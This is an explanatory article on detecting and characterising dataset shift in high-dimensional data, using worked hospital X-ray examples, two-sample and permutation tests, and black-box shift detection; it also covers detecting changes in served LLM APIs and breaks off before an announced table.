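# Detecting and Characterising Dataset Shift in High-Dimensional Data

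## What is dataset shift, and what does it mean to detect it?

Dataset shift is a difference between the data used to build a machine-learning model and the data the model receives in use. Developers typically train a model on labelled examples to predict the label from the input, then measure its accuracy on other examples of the same kind. That measurement applies to later inputs only if those inputs and their labels follow the same pattern. The pattern may change when a hospital buys a new scanner or during an epidemic, but the model goes on producing predictions as before.

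Statisticians have well-established methods for checking whether two samples of a single quantity, such as patient age, differ. Images, text and tables with many columns are harder because they are high-dimensional. A chest X-ray of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels contains a million numbers, and the way those numbers vary together can change even when each one looks normal on its own. The labels needed to detect a loss of accuracy often arrive late or never.

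### Three kinds of shift

Let x be an input and y its label. The source distribution, p(x, y), gives the probability of each pair (x, y) in the data used to build the model. The target distribution, q(x, y), gives the same for the data the model is applied to. Dataset shift means that p(x, y) and q(x, y) differ. The developer usually has a labelled sample from p but only unlabelled inputs from q. Part of the labelled sample serves as the reference sample for comparisons.

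*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) describes a hypothetical classifier trained in August to recognise pneumonia in chest X-rays. In the training data, 0.1% of patients have pneumonia, and for several months the classifier flags about that share. In January it flags 5%. The classifier is the same, so the X-rays must have changed, but the figure alone does not show why. More patients may be sick, or the hospital may have installed a new scanner whose images the classifier misreads. Doctors might also have revised their criteria for diagnosing pneumonia, which would change the correct labels but could leave the X-rays unchanged.

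The usual names for these events come from splitting the joint distribution into two factors, which probability theory allows in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y)

Here p(x) is the distribution of X-rays regardless of diagnosis, and p(y|x) is the probability of pneumonia given a particular X-ray. In the other split, p(y) is the share of patients with pneumonia (the prevalence), and p(x|y) describes how the X-rays of sick patients, or of healthy ones, tend to look. In each kind of shift one factor changes while its partner stays fixed:

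- Covariate shift: q(x, y) = q(x) p(y|x). The inputs change and the relation of label to input stays the same.
- Label shift: q(x, y) = q(y) p(x|y). The proportions of the labels change and the inputs within each label stay the same.
- Concept shift: q(x, y) = p(x) q(y|x). The relation of label to input changes, here with the inputs as they were.

Applied to the hospital, with the same patients before and after in the scanner case, the four factors behave as follows.

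| Event | X-rays overall | Diagnosis given the X-ray | Prevalence | X-rays given the diagnosis | Kind of shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New scanner | change | same | same | change | covariate |
| More sick patients | change | changes | changes | same | label |
| New diagnostic criteria | same | changes | usually changes | change | concept |

The table's example of more sick patients also involves a change in p(y|x), because the same X-ray is more likely to indicate pneumonia when the disease is more common. If an X-ray is 200 times as common among pneumonia patients as among others, Bayes' rule gives a 17% probability of pneumonia at a prevalence of 0.1% and a 91% probability at a prevalence of 5%. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) notes, in restating a common taxonomy of shifts, that p(y|x) need not stay the same under label shift. Under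 label shift, however, the new p(y|x) can be calculated from the old data and the new prevalence. This is not possible after a change in diagnostic criteria, so it makes sense to reserve the term concept shift for changes in p(y|x) that the class proportions do not explain.

Calling the scanner row covariate shift is also an approximation, though often a reasonable one. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, count a change of scanner as covariate shift, along with changes in patient demographics. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, separate the two. They add the patient's true anatomy as an unobserved variable, and distinguish a change in the anatomy (population shift, their nearest equivalent of covariate shift) from a change in how the machine renders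 it (acquisition shift). The distinction matters if, for example, a new scanner gives healthy lungs the grey haze that used to indicate fluid. The same pixels then indicate something different, so p(y|x) has changed.

The definitions can also overlap. Suppose every X-ray showed beyond doubt whether the patient had pneumonia. Then p(y|x) would be 0 or 1 before and after an epidemic, so a rise in prevalence would count as both label shift and covariate shift. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) removes the ambiguity by requiring that covariate shift also alter p(x|y).

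The natural split depends on how the labels were produced. Castro and colleagues suggest asking whether digitally editing the image would have changed the label. A laboratory result would stay the same, because the disease causes both the result and the appearance of the image, so p(x|y) is the plausible distribution to hold fixed. A radiologist's reading would change, because the image causes the reading, so p(y|x) is the better candidate. Labels taken from radiology reports fall between these two cases, because the radiologist may also have seen blood tests.

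Label shift is also called prevalence shift, prior probability shift or target shift. Researchers who work on data streams prefer the word "drift". The survey *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) lists "virtual drift" and "data drift" as names for a change in p(x), and "real drift" and "concept drift" as names for a change in p(y|x).

### Detection as a two-sample test

Since target data usually lack labels, detection normally uses only the inputs. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) treats detection as a two-sample test, a statistical test of whether two samples come from the same distribution. The null hypothesis is p(x) = q(x).

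The analyst picks a statistic, a single number computed from both samples that tends to be larger the more they differ. The p-value is the probability of getting a statistic at least as large as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. Before looking at the data, the analyst also chooses a significance level, often 5%. The test raises an alarm when the p-value is at or below this level. The significance level is therefore the rate of false alarms (Type I errors) that the test allows when nothing has changed. A missed shift is a Type II error, and the power of the test is its probability of detecting a given shift.

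A test's power therefore depends on the kind of shift and the number of X-rays. The same test may almost always detect a tripling of prevalence but rarely detect a slight loss of contrast, and both detection rates rise with more X-rays. *Kernel Two-Sample Tests for Manifold Data* (2021) uses the standard term "consistent" for tests whose power approaches 1 as the samples grow. With enough data, a consistent test will raise an alarm over a difference too small to matter. The absence of an alarm in a small batch is weak evidence that nothing has changed. A p-value describes how unusual the data would be if the distributions were the same, so a p-value of 0.03 does not mean there is a 3% chance that they are.

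To compute a p-value the analyst needs to know how the statistic behaves when nothing has changed, and for images nobody can write that down. The permutation test gets round the problem by using the data themselves:

1. Compute the statistic on the reference sample of n inputs and the target sample of m inputs.
2. Pool all n + m inputs and ignore where each came from.
3. Shuffle the pool, then deal n inputs into a mock reference sample and the remaining m into a mock target sample.
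4. Compute the statistic on the mock samples, and repeat the shuffling M times, say 999.
5. Count the shuffles whose statistic matches or exceeds the original one. The p-value is (1 + count) / (1 + M).

If p(x) and q(x) are equal, the origin of an input carries no information, so the real arrangement is like any other random arrangement and has at most a 5% chance of ranking in the top 5%. Ramdas, Barber and colleagues (2022) explain in *Permutation tests using arbitrary permutation distributions* that the added 1s count the real arrangement among the rest. Without them, the p-value could be zero.

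With very small samples, one can check every possible division by hand. Suppose four reference X-rays have average brightness 41, 44, 46 and 49, and four new ones have 52, 55, 57 and 60. The statistic is the absolute difference between the two group means, which is 11. There are 70 ways to divide eight images into two groups of four, and only the real division and the same division with the groups swapped give a difference that large. The p-value is therefore 2/70, or 0.029, and the test raises an alarm at the 5% level. If the 49 and the 52 are exchanged, so that the samples overlap slightly, the difference falls to 9.5. Four divisions now give a difference at least that large, so the p-value is 0.057 and the test raises no alarm. With three images in each group there would be only 20 divisions, and the p-value could never fall below 0.1, however different the images were.

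The guarantee on false alarms holds for any statistic the analyst chooses before seeing the data, as the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. It also holds in any number of dimensions, but it doesn't ensure that the test will detect a shift. For example, a test based on average brightness will miss a scanner that sharpens edges without changing the average.

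The guarantee also requires the inputs to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable under the null hypothesis. Several images of one patient break this condition because they resemble one another. Each examination in the mammography dataset that Roschewitz and colleagues used has four images, so they shuffled whole examinations. Shuffling single images would have raised the false alarm rate. Shortcuts in the shuffling, such as using only some of the possible arrangements, can also raise it. Ramdas and colleagues construct an example with four numbers from the same distribution and three hand-picked arrangements, in which the naive p-value is 1/3 half of the time. A valid p-value would be that low at most a third of the time.

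### What inputs without labels cannot reveal

Suppose that, of 1,000 X-rays, 900 are clear, 60 show a faint opacity and 40 a dense one. Under the old criteria, doctors diagnose pneumonia only in the 40 dense cases, and the classifier has learned to do the same without error. The hospital then adopts criteria that also count the faint cases as pneumonia. The next 1,000 X-rays have the same mix, but the classifier still flags only the 40 dense cases. It misses the 60 faint ones, so its accuracy drops from 100% to 94%.

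Nothing in the X-rays distinguishes the two situations, so neither the classifier's outputs nor anything else computed from the X-rays can distinguish them. A test at the 5% level would raise an alarm in at most 5% of such batches, just as it would if the criteria had never changed, and more data or a better statistic would not help. Tasche (2023), in *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation*, makes the general point that without target labels, nobody can tell apart two joint distributions that have the same distribution of inputs.

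*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) tests this limit in two domains. Under pure concept drift, every label-free measure changed by exactly zero in every time window. This result was inevitable, so it is more a check of the set-up than new evidence for the limit.

An identity that Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2022), in *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics*, use makes it possible to say how much of a shift the inputs carry. It concerns the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is zero only when they coincide. The divergence of the joint distributions splits in the same two ways as the distributions themselves:

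KL(x, y) = KL(x) + KL(y|x) = KL(y) + KL(x|y)

A detector without labels can measure only KL(x). For the new criteria, KL(x) is zero and the whole shift is in KL(y|x). When true prevalence rises from 0.1% to 5%, KL(x|y) is zero and KL(y) is about 0.148 nats, so KL(x), the shift in the X-rays, is at most 0.148. It is smaller than that by KL(y|x), which measures how much p(y|x) has changed. Label shift is therefore visible in the inputs, but it is generally smaller there than in the labels.

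Real concept shifts often come with some change in the inputs. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) calls this combination mixture drift and counts it as detectable. But the alarm responds to the change in the inputs, and would be the same if the relationship between inputs and labels had not changed. Detecting the concept shift itself requires labels, though perhaps not many. In the example, 50 randomly chosen X-rays with fresh diagnoses would reveal at least one classifier error about 95% of the time.

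### Batches, single inputs and moments of change

Shift detection tests a batch of inputs, whereas out-of-distribution detection classifies each input as "in" or "out", preferably with a score. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a car built for Europe that encounters a Chinese traffic sign. The detector has to classify that sign immediately, without waiting for a batch.

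Detecting shift in a batch and detecting individual out-of-distribution inputs can give opposite results on the same data. A batch of 200 X-rays from January might include ten cases of pneumonia, when we would expect fewer than one at the August rate. Each of the ten is an ordinary pneumonia X-ray that could have appeared in August, so a detector that checks inputs one at a time should not flag any of them, even though the batch is plainly abnormal. Conversely, one knee X-ray among 1,000 chest X-rays is out of distribution but barely changes the distribution of the batch. Rabanser and colleagues say that their tests cannot determine whether a given input belongs to the source distribution. An analyst can still build a batch test from per-input scores by comparing the distributions of those scores in the two samples.

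Change-point detection looks for the moment of change in one long sequence, whereas a two-sample test starts with data already divided into "before" and "after". The change may not happen at a single moment. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) defines a drift by its start and end, and calls the distance between them its width. A hospital that replaces its scanner overnight produces an abrupt drift. If it runs the old and new machines side by side for a month, sending more and more patients to the new one, the drift is gradual. A scanner whose sensor slowly ages produces an incremental drift, with no clear division between before and after.

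### Detecting, characterising and judging harm

Rabanser and colleagues aimed to detect a shift from as few examples as possible, to characterise it (for instance, by identifying inputs that are over-represented in the target data), and to give some guidance on whether it is harmful. They concentrated on detection and called their work on the other two aims preliminary. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026), a later study of drift in e-commerce data, reproduces some of their detection results to validate its own methods.

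Characterisation matters because the remedy depends on the kind of shift. Roschewitz and colleagues note that lightly recalibrating the model's outputs can often correct for a change in prevalence, but may badly damage the model if the images have changed instead. Harmonising images from different scanners helps with a new scanner but fails when prevalence has changed. As Tasche points out, unlabelled data are not enough to determine which of the two has happened, so choosing a remedy requires outside knowledge, such as the date the scanner arrived.

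Whether a shift is harmful is a separate question, and it is hard to answer because the natural measure, accuracy on the target data, requires labels. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that estimating this accuracy from unlabelled data is impossible without assumptions about the nature of the shift. The strength of a detector's alarm does not measure harm either. A scanner that prints a new logo in the corner of every X-ray could set off a sensitive detector at once without reducing the classifier's accuracy, while the new criteria in the example above lower its accuracy by six points without changing the inputs.

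## Why do deployed models need monitoring for shift?

A deployed model keeps making predictions without reporting an error when its inputs change, because its calculation does not test whether they resemble the training data. A simple X-ray classifier multiplies the pixel values by fixed weights, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. It can do this for any image of the right size. The surrounding software usually rejects a missing file or an image with the wrong dimensions, but accepts a valid image from an unfamiliar scanner.

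The classifier's probability is also an unreliable warning of shift. Suppose the weighted sum for an X-ray is 2. The usual formula for turning a sum s into a probability, 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), gives 88%. If a new scanner doubles every pixel value, the sum becomes 4 and the probability rises to 98%. The classifier is now more confident about the same patient, even though the new image is unlike those in its training data.

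### Why tracking accuracy is not enough

When correct labels are quick and cheap to obtain, the most direct way to check a deployed model is to compare its predictions with them. However, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists the lack of good reference labels among the barriers to monitoring. It cites research that describes labels after deployment as often delayed, costly or entirely unavailable.

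Delays in learning the true outcomes matter because the model stays in use in the meantime. A lender that predicts whether borrowers will default within a year has to wait a year to learn all the outcomes, and by then it has used the model on another year's applicants.

It is easy to underestimate how many labels are needed to monitor a model's accuracy. Suppose the accuracy of a hospital's pneumonia classifier falls from 95% to 90%. For an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the 5% significance level, the hospital needs correct diagnoses for about 180 randomly chosen X-rays, and it needs a fresh set for every check. If 5% of patients have pneumonia, only about nine of the 180 X-rays will come from patients with the disease, which is too few to estimate reliably how often the classifier misses it.

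Some labels never arrive. The lender will not learn whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. Similarly, a hospital whose doctors re-examine only the X-rays that the classifier flags will not learn which cases it missed. In the earlier example of new diagnostic criteria, the doctors would never re-examine the 60 missed cases, so the classifier's measured accuracy would stay perfect.

User feedback is a poor substitute for monitoring. A participant in one of NIST's workshops warned that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys, or answer them only when unhappy. A rise in complaints may therefore reflect who chose to answer.

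A test on the inputs cannot detect every kind of shift, but it can run as soon as a batch arrives and can indicate when new labels are worth paying for.

### Evidence that models get worse in use

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, presented their work as the first analysis of how models age. They used four standard types of model: ridge regression, random forest, gradient boosting and a neural network. Their 32 datasets covered weather in Basel, patient delays at four outpatient facilities, flight delays at 15 US airports and the prices of 11 stocks. They ran 20,000 simulated deployments, each with the same steps:

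1. Choose a random deployment date and train the model on the year of data before it.
2. Measure the model's mean squared error on test data from the time of training.
3. Choose a random age for the model and measure its error on data from that many days later.
4. Divide the later error by the earlier one, so that a ratio of 2 means the error has doubled.

They reported degradation in 91% of the 128 model-dataset pairs, though the pattern varied a good deal. On one weather dataset, the neural network performed well for about a year, then deteriorated sharply, while ridge regression stayed accurate throughout. In other cases the typical error remained reasonable but the spread of errors widened, which a monitor that tracks only average error could miss.

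The 91% figure should be read with some caution. The paper sets no threshold for how much the error must grow to count as degradation. The pairs are not independent, since nearby airports share storms and the 11 stocks share a market. All the models predicted a single number from a modest set of variables, so the percentage is weak evidence about image classifiers or language models.

Vela and colleagues also conclude that ageing is separate from drift in the data, partly because they chose datasets with no abrupt changes in the quantity to be predicted. That argument is weaker than their experiment. The expected error of a fixed model depends only on the joint distribution of inputs and labels. If the error rises and stays high, either that distribution has changed or the first test was unusually easy, perhaps because its data came from the same period as the training data. A smooth plot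 of the predicted quantity is not enough to rule out either explanation.

Models retrained on a fixed schedule still need monitoring. According to the same study, retraining requires recent, correct labels, and healthcare and other high-risk industries have preferred not to automate it.

More recently, *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts* grouped periods of hospital records from 2008 to 2019 by how similar their data distributions were, and found an early cluster, 2008 to 2014, and a late one, 2015 to 2019. The recall of random forest models (the share of true cases they find) split in almost the same place, between 2013 and 2014. The association between the data and model performance was statistically significant for every performance measure in the study. This suggests that a change in the data can point to a change in performance, though two quantities that move steadily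 for a decade will each split into an early and a late group even if they are unrelated.

### What official guidance asks for

The NIST report describes problems but sets no requirements for shift detection or performance monitoring. It draws on three workshops held in 2025, with experts from more than ten federal agencies and about 200 from outside government, and on a review of 87 papers. It defines monitoring as any measurement after deployment, so tracking accuracy alone would count. For continuous-monitoring requirements on federal agencies, it refers readers to memorandum M-25-21 from the Office of Management and Budget.

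Rao and colleagues discuss shift under functionality monitoring, which checks whether a system continues to work as intended. They list detecting drift and performance degradation as a barrier, and report that practitioners lack agreed baselines and thresholds for how large a deviation should trigger a review. One participant said it was unclear what the plan is once a monitor has detected an anomaly. Someone has to decide in advance who investigates an alarm and what would justify withdrawing the model, and better statistical tests would not settle those questions.

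### How common is monitoring?

In Gradient Flow's *2025 AI Governance Survey*, 48% of respondents reported that their organisation monitors AI systems in production for accuracy, drift and misuse. The trade publication Dataversity reverses this finding, reporting that 48% do not monitor.

Even the correct version is a rough indication at best:

- The survey's 351 respondents came through two newsletters, industry partners and online advertising, so they are not a random sample of organisations. One of the newsletters belongs to Pacific AI, the vendor that sponsored the survey.
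- Only 30% of organisations had generative AI in production. Some of the 48% must therefore have counted other kinds of AI or answered loosely, and some of those who said no may have had nothing to monitor.
- The share of small companies that monitor is 9% in the list of key findings and 29% in the closing discussion.
- The question combines accuracy, drift and misuse, so a yes doesn't establish that anyone tests for shift.

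Another survey gives a much higher number. According to Help Net Security's *Bridging the AI model governance gap*, 70% of respondents have mechanisms to detect drift or unexpected behaviour, and 30% have no formal monitoring in production. The common practices it lists include periodic manual reviews, which are very different from a two-sample test. Neither survey shows how many organisations test their input data for shift.

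### When the served model changes

In all the cases so far, the model stayed the same and the data changed. Many organisations now use a language model that another company runs, through an application programming interface (API). The provider can change the model or the software around it without telling its customers. The answers may then get worse even though users' requests have not changed.

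Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure bugs that intermittently degraded the responses of its Claude models between August and early September 2025. At the peak, the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, 2026). According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, the company admitted that it had taken too long to notice the problems. A customer's test for input shift would not have detected them, because the bugs were entirely in the service.

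A user can detect this kind of change by sending the same prompts repeatedly and comparing the answers over time. Because the prompts are fixed, a lasting change in the distribution of answers must come from the service. A change in the answers to ordinary traffic is harder to interpret, since the provider may have altered the model or users may have started asking different questions.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, use a two-sample test to check whether two sets of generated text come from the same distribution. They measure the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which both have the same token (a word or piece of a word). Their test statistic, the maximum mean discrepancy, is a distance between distributions that grows when answers from the same source resemble each other more than answers from different sources. In simulations with about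 ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test's median power was 77.4% against changes such as watermarking and quantisation, which stores a model's weights at lower precision to save money. They then compared 31 commercial endpoints (models as served by particular providers) with the Llama weights that Meta had released. The test flagged 11 endpoints, whereas chance alone would flag one or two at the 5% level used in the simulations.

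Hourly testing with long answers is expensive. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a much cheaper method for services that return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gives to possible next tokens. The method sends the letter "x" and requests one token in reply. Log probabilities fluctuate between requests even when the model is unchanged, partly because the server processes each request alongside other people's, so the method averages each token's log probability over several requests in each of the two periods being compared. The test statistic is the absolute difference between the two periods' averages, averaged over all tokens. For two tokens whose averages move from −0.40 to −0.55 and from −1.20 to −1.10, the statistic is (0.15 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.125. A permutation test then gives the p-value.

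They tested the method on 290 slightly altered versions of five open models and compared it with two alternatives. The detection score below is the probability that an altered model has a higher statistic than an unaltered one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | Detection score | Yearly cost of hourly checks |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
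| Gao and colleagues' test | 0.670 | $146 |

The difference in cost is clear, but the gain in detection over the algebra questions is uncertain because the confidence intervals of the top two methods overlap.

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They compared each run of 24 responses with the next 24, and recorded a change only if the statistic exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. A value of 1.0 means token probabilities typically moved by a factor of about 2.7, so they did not count small changes. They still found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected models with publicly available weights, which a user might expect to stay the same.

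No provider confirmed any of them. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply to the researchers' questions. Lambda and Nebius AI declined to share details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly. The method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware or show whether the answers became worse. It also works only on endpoints that return log probabilities. On OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, 23% of the reachable endpoints did.

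The 2026 study removes that last restriction by using only the tokens in the reply. It sets the temperature, which controls the randomness of the model's choices, to its minimum. Most prompts then give the same first token every time, but for a few, the two most likely tokens are almost tied and the reply varies. A tiny change to the model can break the tie, so that only one of the two appears. The researchers call these prompts border inputs, and find them by sending each candidate prompt three times and keeping those that give more than one answer.

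A single border input is a noisy detector. If two tokens are equally likely, three new replies will all be the same a quarter of the time even when nothing has changed. Averaging over five prompts reduces this noise, and the researchers counted only changes that lasted at least four days. Over 23 days, they found such changes on 8 of 53 endpoints. One of the eight matched an entry in Together AI's public changelog, dated 29 January, saying that requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 were redirected to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512.

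## How does a shift detector for high-dimensional data work?

A common way to detect shift in high-dimensional data is to turn each input into a short list of numbers, called the representation, and run a two-sample test on the representations. This is a compromise between testing all million pixels of an X-ray, which is slow and makes small shifts hard to detect, and testing only its average brightness, which misses most of what can change.

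### From inputs to an alarm

Rabanser and colleagues describe the procedure for images. In outline, the analyst has to:

1. Fit a reduction on the training data. A reduction is a function that turns an input of D numbers into a representation of K numbers, where K is much smaller than D.
2. Apply the reduction to the target sample and to a reference sample of source inputs that played no part in step 1.
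3. Run a two-sample test on the two sets of representations. A test for single variables has to run K times, once for each component.
4. Combine the p-values if there are several.
5. Raise an alarm if the result is significant at the chosen level.

Their main experiments used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs with 3,072 numbers each. For MNIST, they fitted the reductions on 50,000 images, kept 10,000 unaltered as source data and altered another 10,000 as target data. They set K to 32 for the reductions that allow K to be chosen.

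Step 2 calls for held-out data because a fitted model behaves differently on its training data than on new data. A neural network, for instance, is usually more confident about its training images than about new ones. If the analyst used the training images as the reference sample, a test on confidence could raise an alarm over new images from the same distribution. With held-out data, the reduction is a fixed function that neither sample has influenced. If p(x) and q(x) are equal, the two sets of representations therefore have the same distribution, and the test has the intended false-alarm rate.

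A shift can change the inputs without changing their representations, because many different inputs share one representation. Rabanser and colleagues concede that such cases are trivial to construct, but speculate that they are very unlikely unless someone is trying to fool the detector.

### Ways to shorten an input

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the training inputs vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. An input's representation is its position along the first K directions. On CIFAR-10, the first 32 directions account for roughly 80% of the variance. PCA picks directions only by how much the training inputs vary along them, and a shift confined to the other 3,040 directions leaves the representation unchanged.

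Sparse random projection needs no fitting. Each of the K outputs is a weighted sum of the D inputs, with random weights:

- +√(v/K) with probability 1/(2v)
- −√(v/K) with probability 1/(2v)
- 0 with probability 1 − 1/v

Here v = √D. Rabanser and colleagues print v = 1/√D, but that would make the probabilities exceed 1. For MNIST, v is 28, so each output uses about 28 of the 784 pixels, adding some and subtracting others. The scaling preserves the squared distance between two images on average, though any single projection will stretch some distances and shrink others.

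An autoencoder is a neural network made of an encoder φ, which compresses the input to K numbers, and a decoder ψ, which estimates the input from them. Training adjusts both to reduce the reconstruction error, ‖x − ψ(φ(x))‖², and the detector then uses only the encoder. Unlike PCA, an autoencoder can capture curved patterns in the data. Rabanser and colleagues also tried an untrained autoencoder, whose encoder keeps its random starting weights and so acts as a random projection with non-linear steps. Their encoder had three convolutional layers, which combine neighbouring pixels, so even with random weights its outputs depend on local patterns such as edges.

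An analyst can also use a network already trained on other data, such as a large collection of photographs or text. The analyst usually removes the network's last layer and uses the numbers that would have fed into it, called an embedding. ResNet-18, a common image network, gives 512 of them. Because the network was not trained on the source or target data, all the source data can serve as the reference sample. However, the embedding reflects what was useful for the original task. A network that learned to recognise animals under any lighting may discard the change in brightness that a new scanner introduces. Rabanser and colleagues did not include such embeddings in their comparison.

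The last option is the deployed classifier itself. Its soft output is a list of C probabilities, one for each class, and its hard output is the single most probable class. Black-box shift detection (BBSD) tests for shift in these outputs instead of in the inputs. It adds almost no computation, since the classifier produces the outputs anyway, and it works even when the classifier's internal workings are hidden. A domain classifier, trained to tell source inputs from target inputs, can also reduce each input to one score, but it has to learn from the target data, so it needs a different procedure.

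### Why predictions can stand in for labels

Lipton and colleagues proved that, under label shift, predicted labels are enough to tell whether the true labels have shifted, even though reducing a million pixels to one predicted label seems to discard nearly all the information.

Write ŷ for the predicted label. The classifier computes ŷ from x alone, and under label shift the inputs within each true label keep the same distribution. The classifier must therefore make each prediction equally often within each true label, before and after the shift:

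q(ŷ|y) = p(ŷ|y)

The overall share of each prediction is an average over the true labels:

q(ŷ) = Σ_y p(ŷ|y) q(y)

Now let C be the confusion matrix, whose entry in row i and column j is the probability of predicting class i when the true class is j. In matrix form, the distribution of predictions is C times the distribution of labels. This is true of the source data too, and subtracting one equation from the other gives

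change in predictions = C × (change in labels)

If C is invertible, it maps every nonzero change in the label distribution to a nonzero change in the distribution of predictions, so the distribution of predictions changes exactly when the label distribution does.

The same equation gives the new prevalence. In the hospital example, the pneumonia classifier flagged 0.1% of X-rays in August and 5% in January. Suppose it flags 80% of patients with pneumonia and 0.02% of those without. At a prevalence of 0.1%, it would flag 0.001 × 0.8 + 0.999 × 0.0002, or about 0.1%, which matches August. For January, the prevalence π must satisfy 0.05 = 0.8π + 0.0002(1 − π), so π is about 6.2%. Lipton and colleagues suspected that the true prevalence in such a case would be above 5%, because a classifier trained when the disease was rare would probably flag too few doubtful cases.

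The proof relies on three assumptions:

- The shift is a label shift.
- Every label in the target data also occurs in the source data.
- The confusion matrix is invertible.

The analyst can check the third with labelled source data. For two classes, it fails only if the classifier flags sick and healthy patients at the same rate. Lipton and colleagues say that it typically holds when the classifier predicts each class more often for that class's own members than for members of any other. This condition is sufficient for two or three classes, but not for four. Consider a classifier with these rates:

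| True class | Predicts A | Predicts B | Predicts C | Predicts D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0% | 25% | 25% |
| B | 0% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| C | 25% | 25% | 50% | 0% |
| D | 25% | 25% | 0% | 50% |

A classifier can predict each class most often for that class's own members and still miss a shift. Suppose classes A and B each make up 40% of the source data and C and D 10% each, and these proportions are reversed in the target data. The classifier could predict every class 25% of the time in both datasets, so a test on its predictions would not detect the change. It is safer to require that the classifier get more than half of each class right, which guarantees an invertible confusion matrix for any number of classes.

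The classifier may also never predict a rare class, which leaves a row of zeros in the matrix. Lipton and colleagues suggest merging the rare class with another or using the classifier's soft outputs, since the probability of a rare class can rise without becoming the largest.

Even when the matrix is invertible, a poor classifier makes a poor detector. With two classes, the change in the flagged share equals the change in prevalence multiplied by the difference between the rates at which the classifier flags sick and healthy patients. For the hospital's classifier, the flagged share changes by about 80% of the change in prevalence. For one that flags 60% of sick patients and 40% of healthy ones, it would change by only 20%, and the hospital would need far more X-rays to detect the shift. Lipton and colleagues saw this effect on MNIST when they removed images of the digit 5 from the source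 data. A network trained for five passes through the data detected the shift much more reliably than the same network after one pass. They suggest choosing the classifier whose confusion matrix has the largest minimum singular value, a measure of how far the matrix is from being non-invertible.

If the shift is not label shift, only half of the result holds. When p(x) has not changed, neither has the distribution of the outputs, so a test on the outputs still has the correct rate of false alarms, and an alarm is still evidence that p(x) has changed. But the absence of an alarm is much weaker evidence that p(x) has stayed the same. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have pneumonia, and the classifier flags 45 of them along with 5 healthy patients. After a change of scanner, it flags 25 sick patients and 25 healthy ones. It flags 5% of X-rays both times, so no test on the hard outputs can detect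 the change, even though accuracy has fallen from 99% to 95%. A test on the soft outputs might still detect it, because the probabilities behind the decisions have probably changed.

The prevalence estimate also becomes unreliable. If a new scanner had caused the jump in flagged X-rays from 0.1% to 5%, the formula would still give a prevalence of 6.2%, though no more patients were sick than before. To check for this, Lipton and colleagues propose reweighting the source examples to match the estimated label proportions, then comparing the reweighted inputs with the target inputs. A large remaining difference suggests that the inputs within each label have changed.

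### Testing one component at a time

When the representation is a list of continuous numbers, such as 32 principal components, the simplest approach is to test each component separately with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test. For each value t, let F_p(t) be the share of reference inputs whose component is at most t, and F_q(t) the same share for the target sample. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two:

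Z = max over t of |F_p(t) − F_q(t)|

If 60% of reference X-rays score below 0.3 on some component but only 35% of new ones do, Z is at least 0.25.

The KS test is convenient because, for a continuous variable and independent inputs, the behaviour of Z under the null hypothesis does not depend on what the common distribution is. The analyst can use a formula instead of thousands of shuffles. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, give the large-sample version. With n reference and m target inputs,

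P(√(nm/(n+m)) · Z > x) ≈ 2(e^(−2x²) − e^(−8x²) + e^(−18x²) − …)

For the small p-values that matter in testing, the first term is nearly equal to the whole sum. If many inputs share the same value, as when a classifier gives thousands of images a probability of exactly 0, the formula overstates the p-value, so the test raises fewer false alarms than the analyst has allowed and misses more shifts.

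Running many tests makes a false alarm more likely. With 32 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm when nothing has changed is 1 − 0.95³², or 81%. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level α by the number of tests K, so the detector raises an alarm only if the smallest p-value is below α/K. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so the overall false alarm rate is at most K × α/K = α. This holds regardless of how the components depend on one another.

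The correction comes at a price, because each component now has to show a larger gap. Setting the first term of the formula equal to α/K and solving for the gap gives, for n inputs on each side,

Z = √(ln(2K/α) / n)

The table gives the results for 100 inputs per side and an overall level of 5%. The fourth column shows how far the mean of a normally distributed component must move for the true gap to reach the threshold. The last column shows how many inputs per side would bring the threshold back to 0.192.

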